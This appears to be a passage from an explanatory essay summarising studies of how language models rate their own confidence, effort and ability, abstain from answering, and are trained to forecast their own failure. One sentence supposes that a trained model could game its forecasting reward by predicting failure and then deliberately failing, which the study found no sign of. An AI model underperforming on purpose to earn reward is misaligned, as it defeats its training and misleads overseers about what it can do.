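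*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate their answers in several ways. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted mistakes better than ratings of confidence did. Effort ratings worked best for reasoning tasks, and confidence or ability ratings for recalling facts. Effort ratings also looked less overoptimistic, but this depends on how the researchers converted them into probabilities, because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right.

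Asking about effort can also help a model decide when not to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of a set of hard questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, 35% of the answers it gave were right if it first considered its confidence, and 39% if it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved. Tasoff and Letzler's participants seemed to overlook the trouble of redeeming a form, so asking about effort might be worth trying with people too.

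Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, asked GPT-4o and three smaller models how well they would do at predicting, for example, medical or financial outcomes. These self-ratings were a less reliable guide to the models' success than the pattern of their predictions, which the researchers could examine before they knew any of the outcomes.

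Finally, developers can train a model to forecast better. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on household tasks in a text-based game. At each step, the model stated its chance of completing the task. The training rewarded both success and forecasts with a low Brier score, so the model received the most reward on average by stating its true chance.

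The average calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the training. A model could also earn forecasting points by predicting failure and then failing on purpose, as the students in section two could have done on a quiz. There was no sign of this, since the model still completed about a fifth of the tasks.

Much of the improvement came from the model learning how rarely it succeeded. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The model also got better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

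Hathidara then compared forecasts between different tasks and between repeated attempts at the same task. The model had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. A person who improved in the same way might realise that they rarely get up for early swims, but still not know on which mornings they will. In a second text-based game, the training did help the model distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, mainly at the first step.
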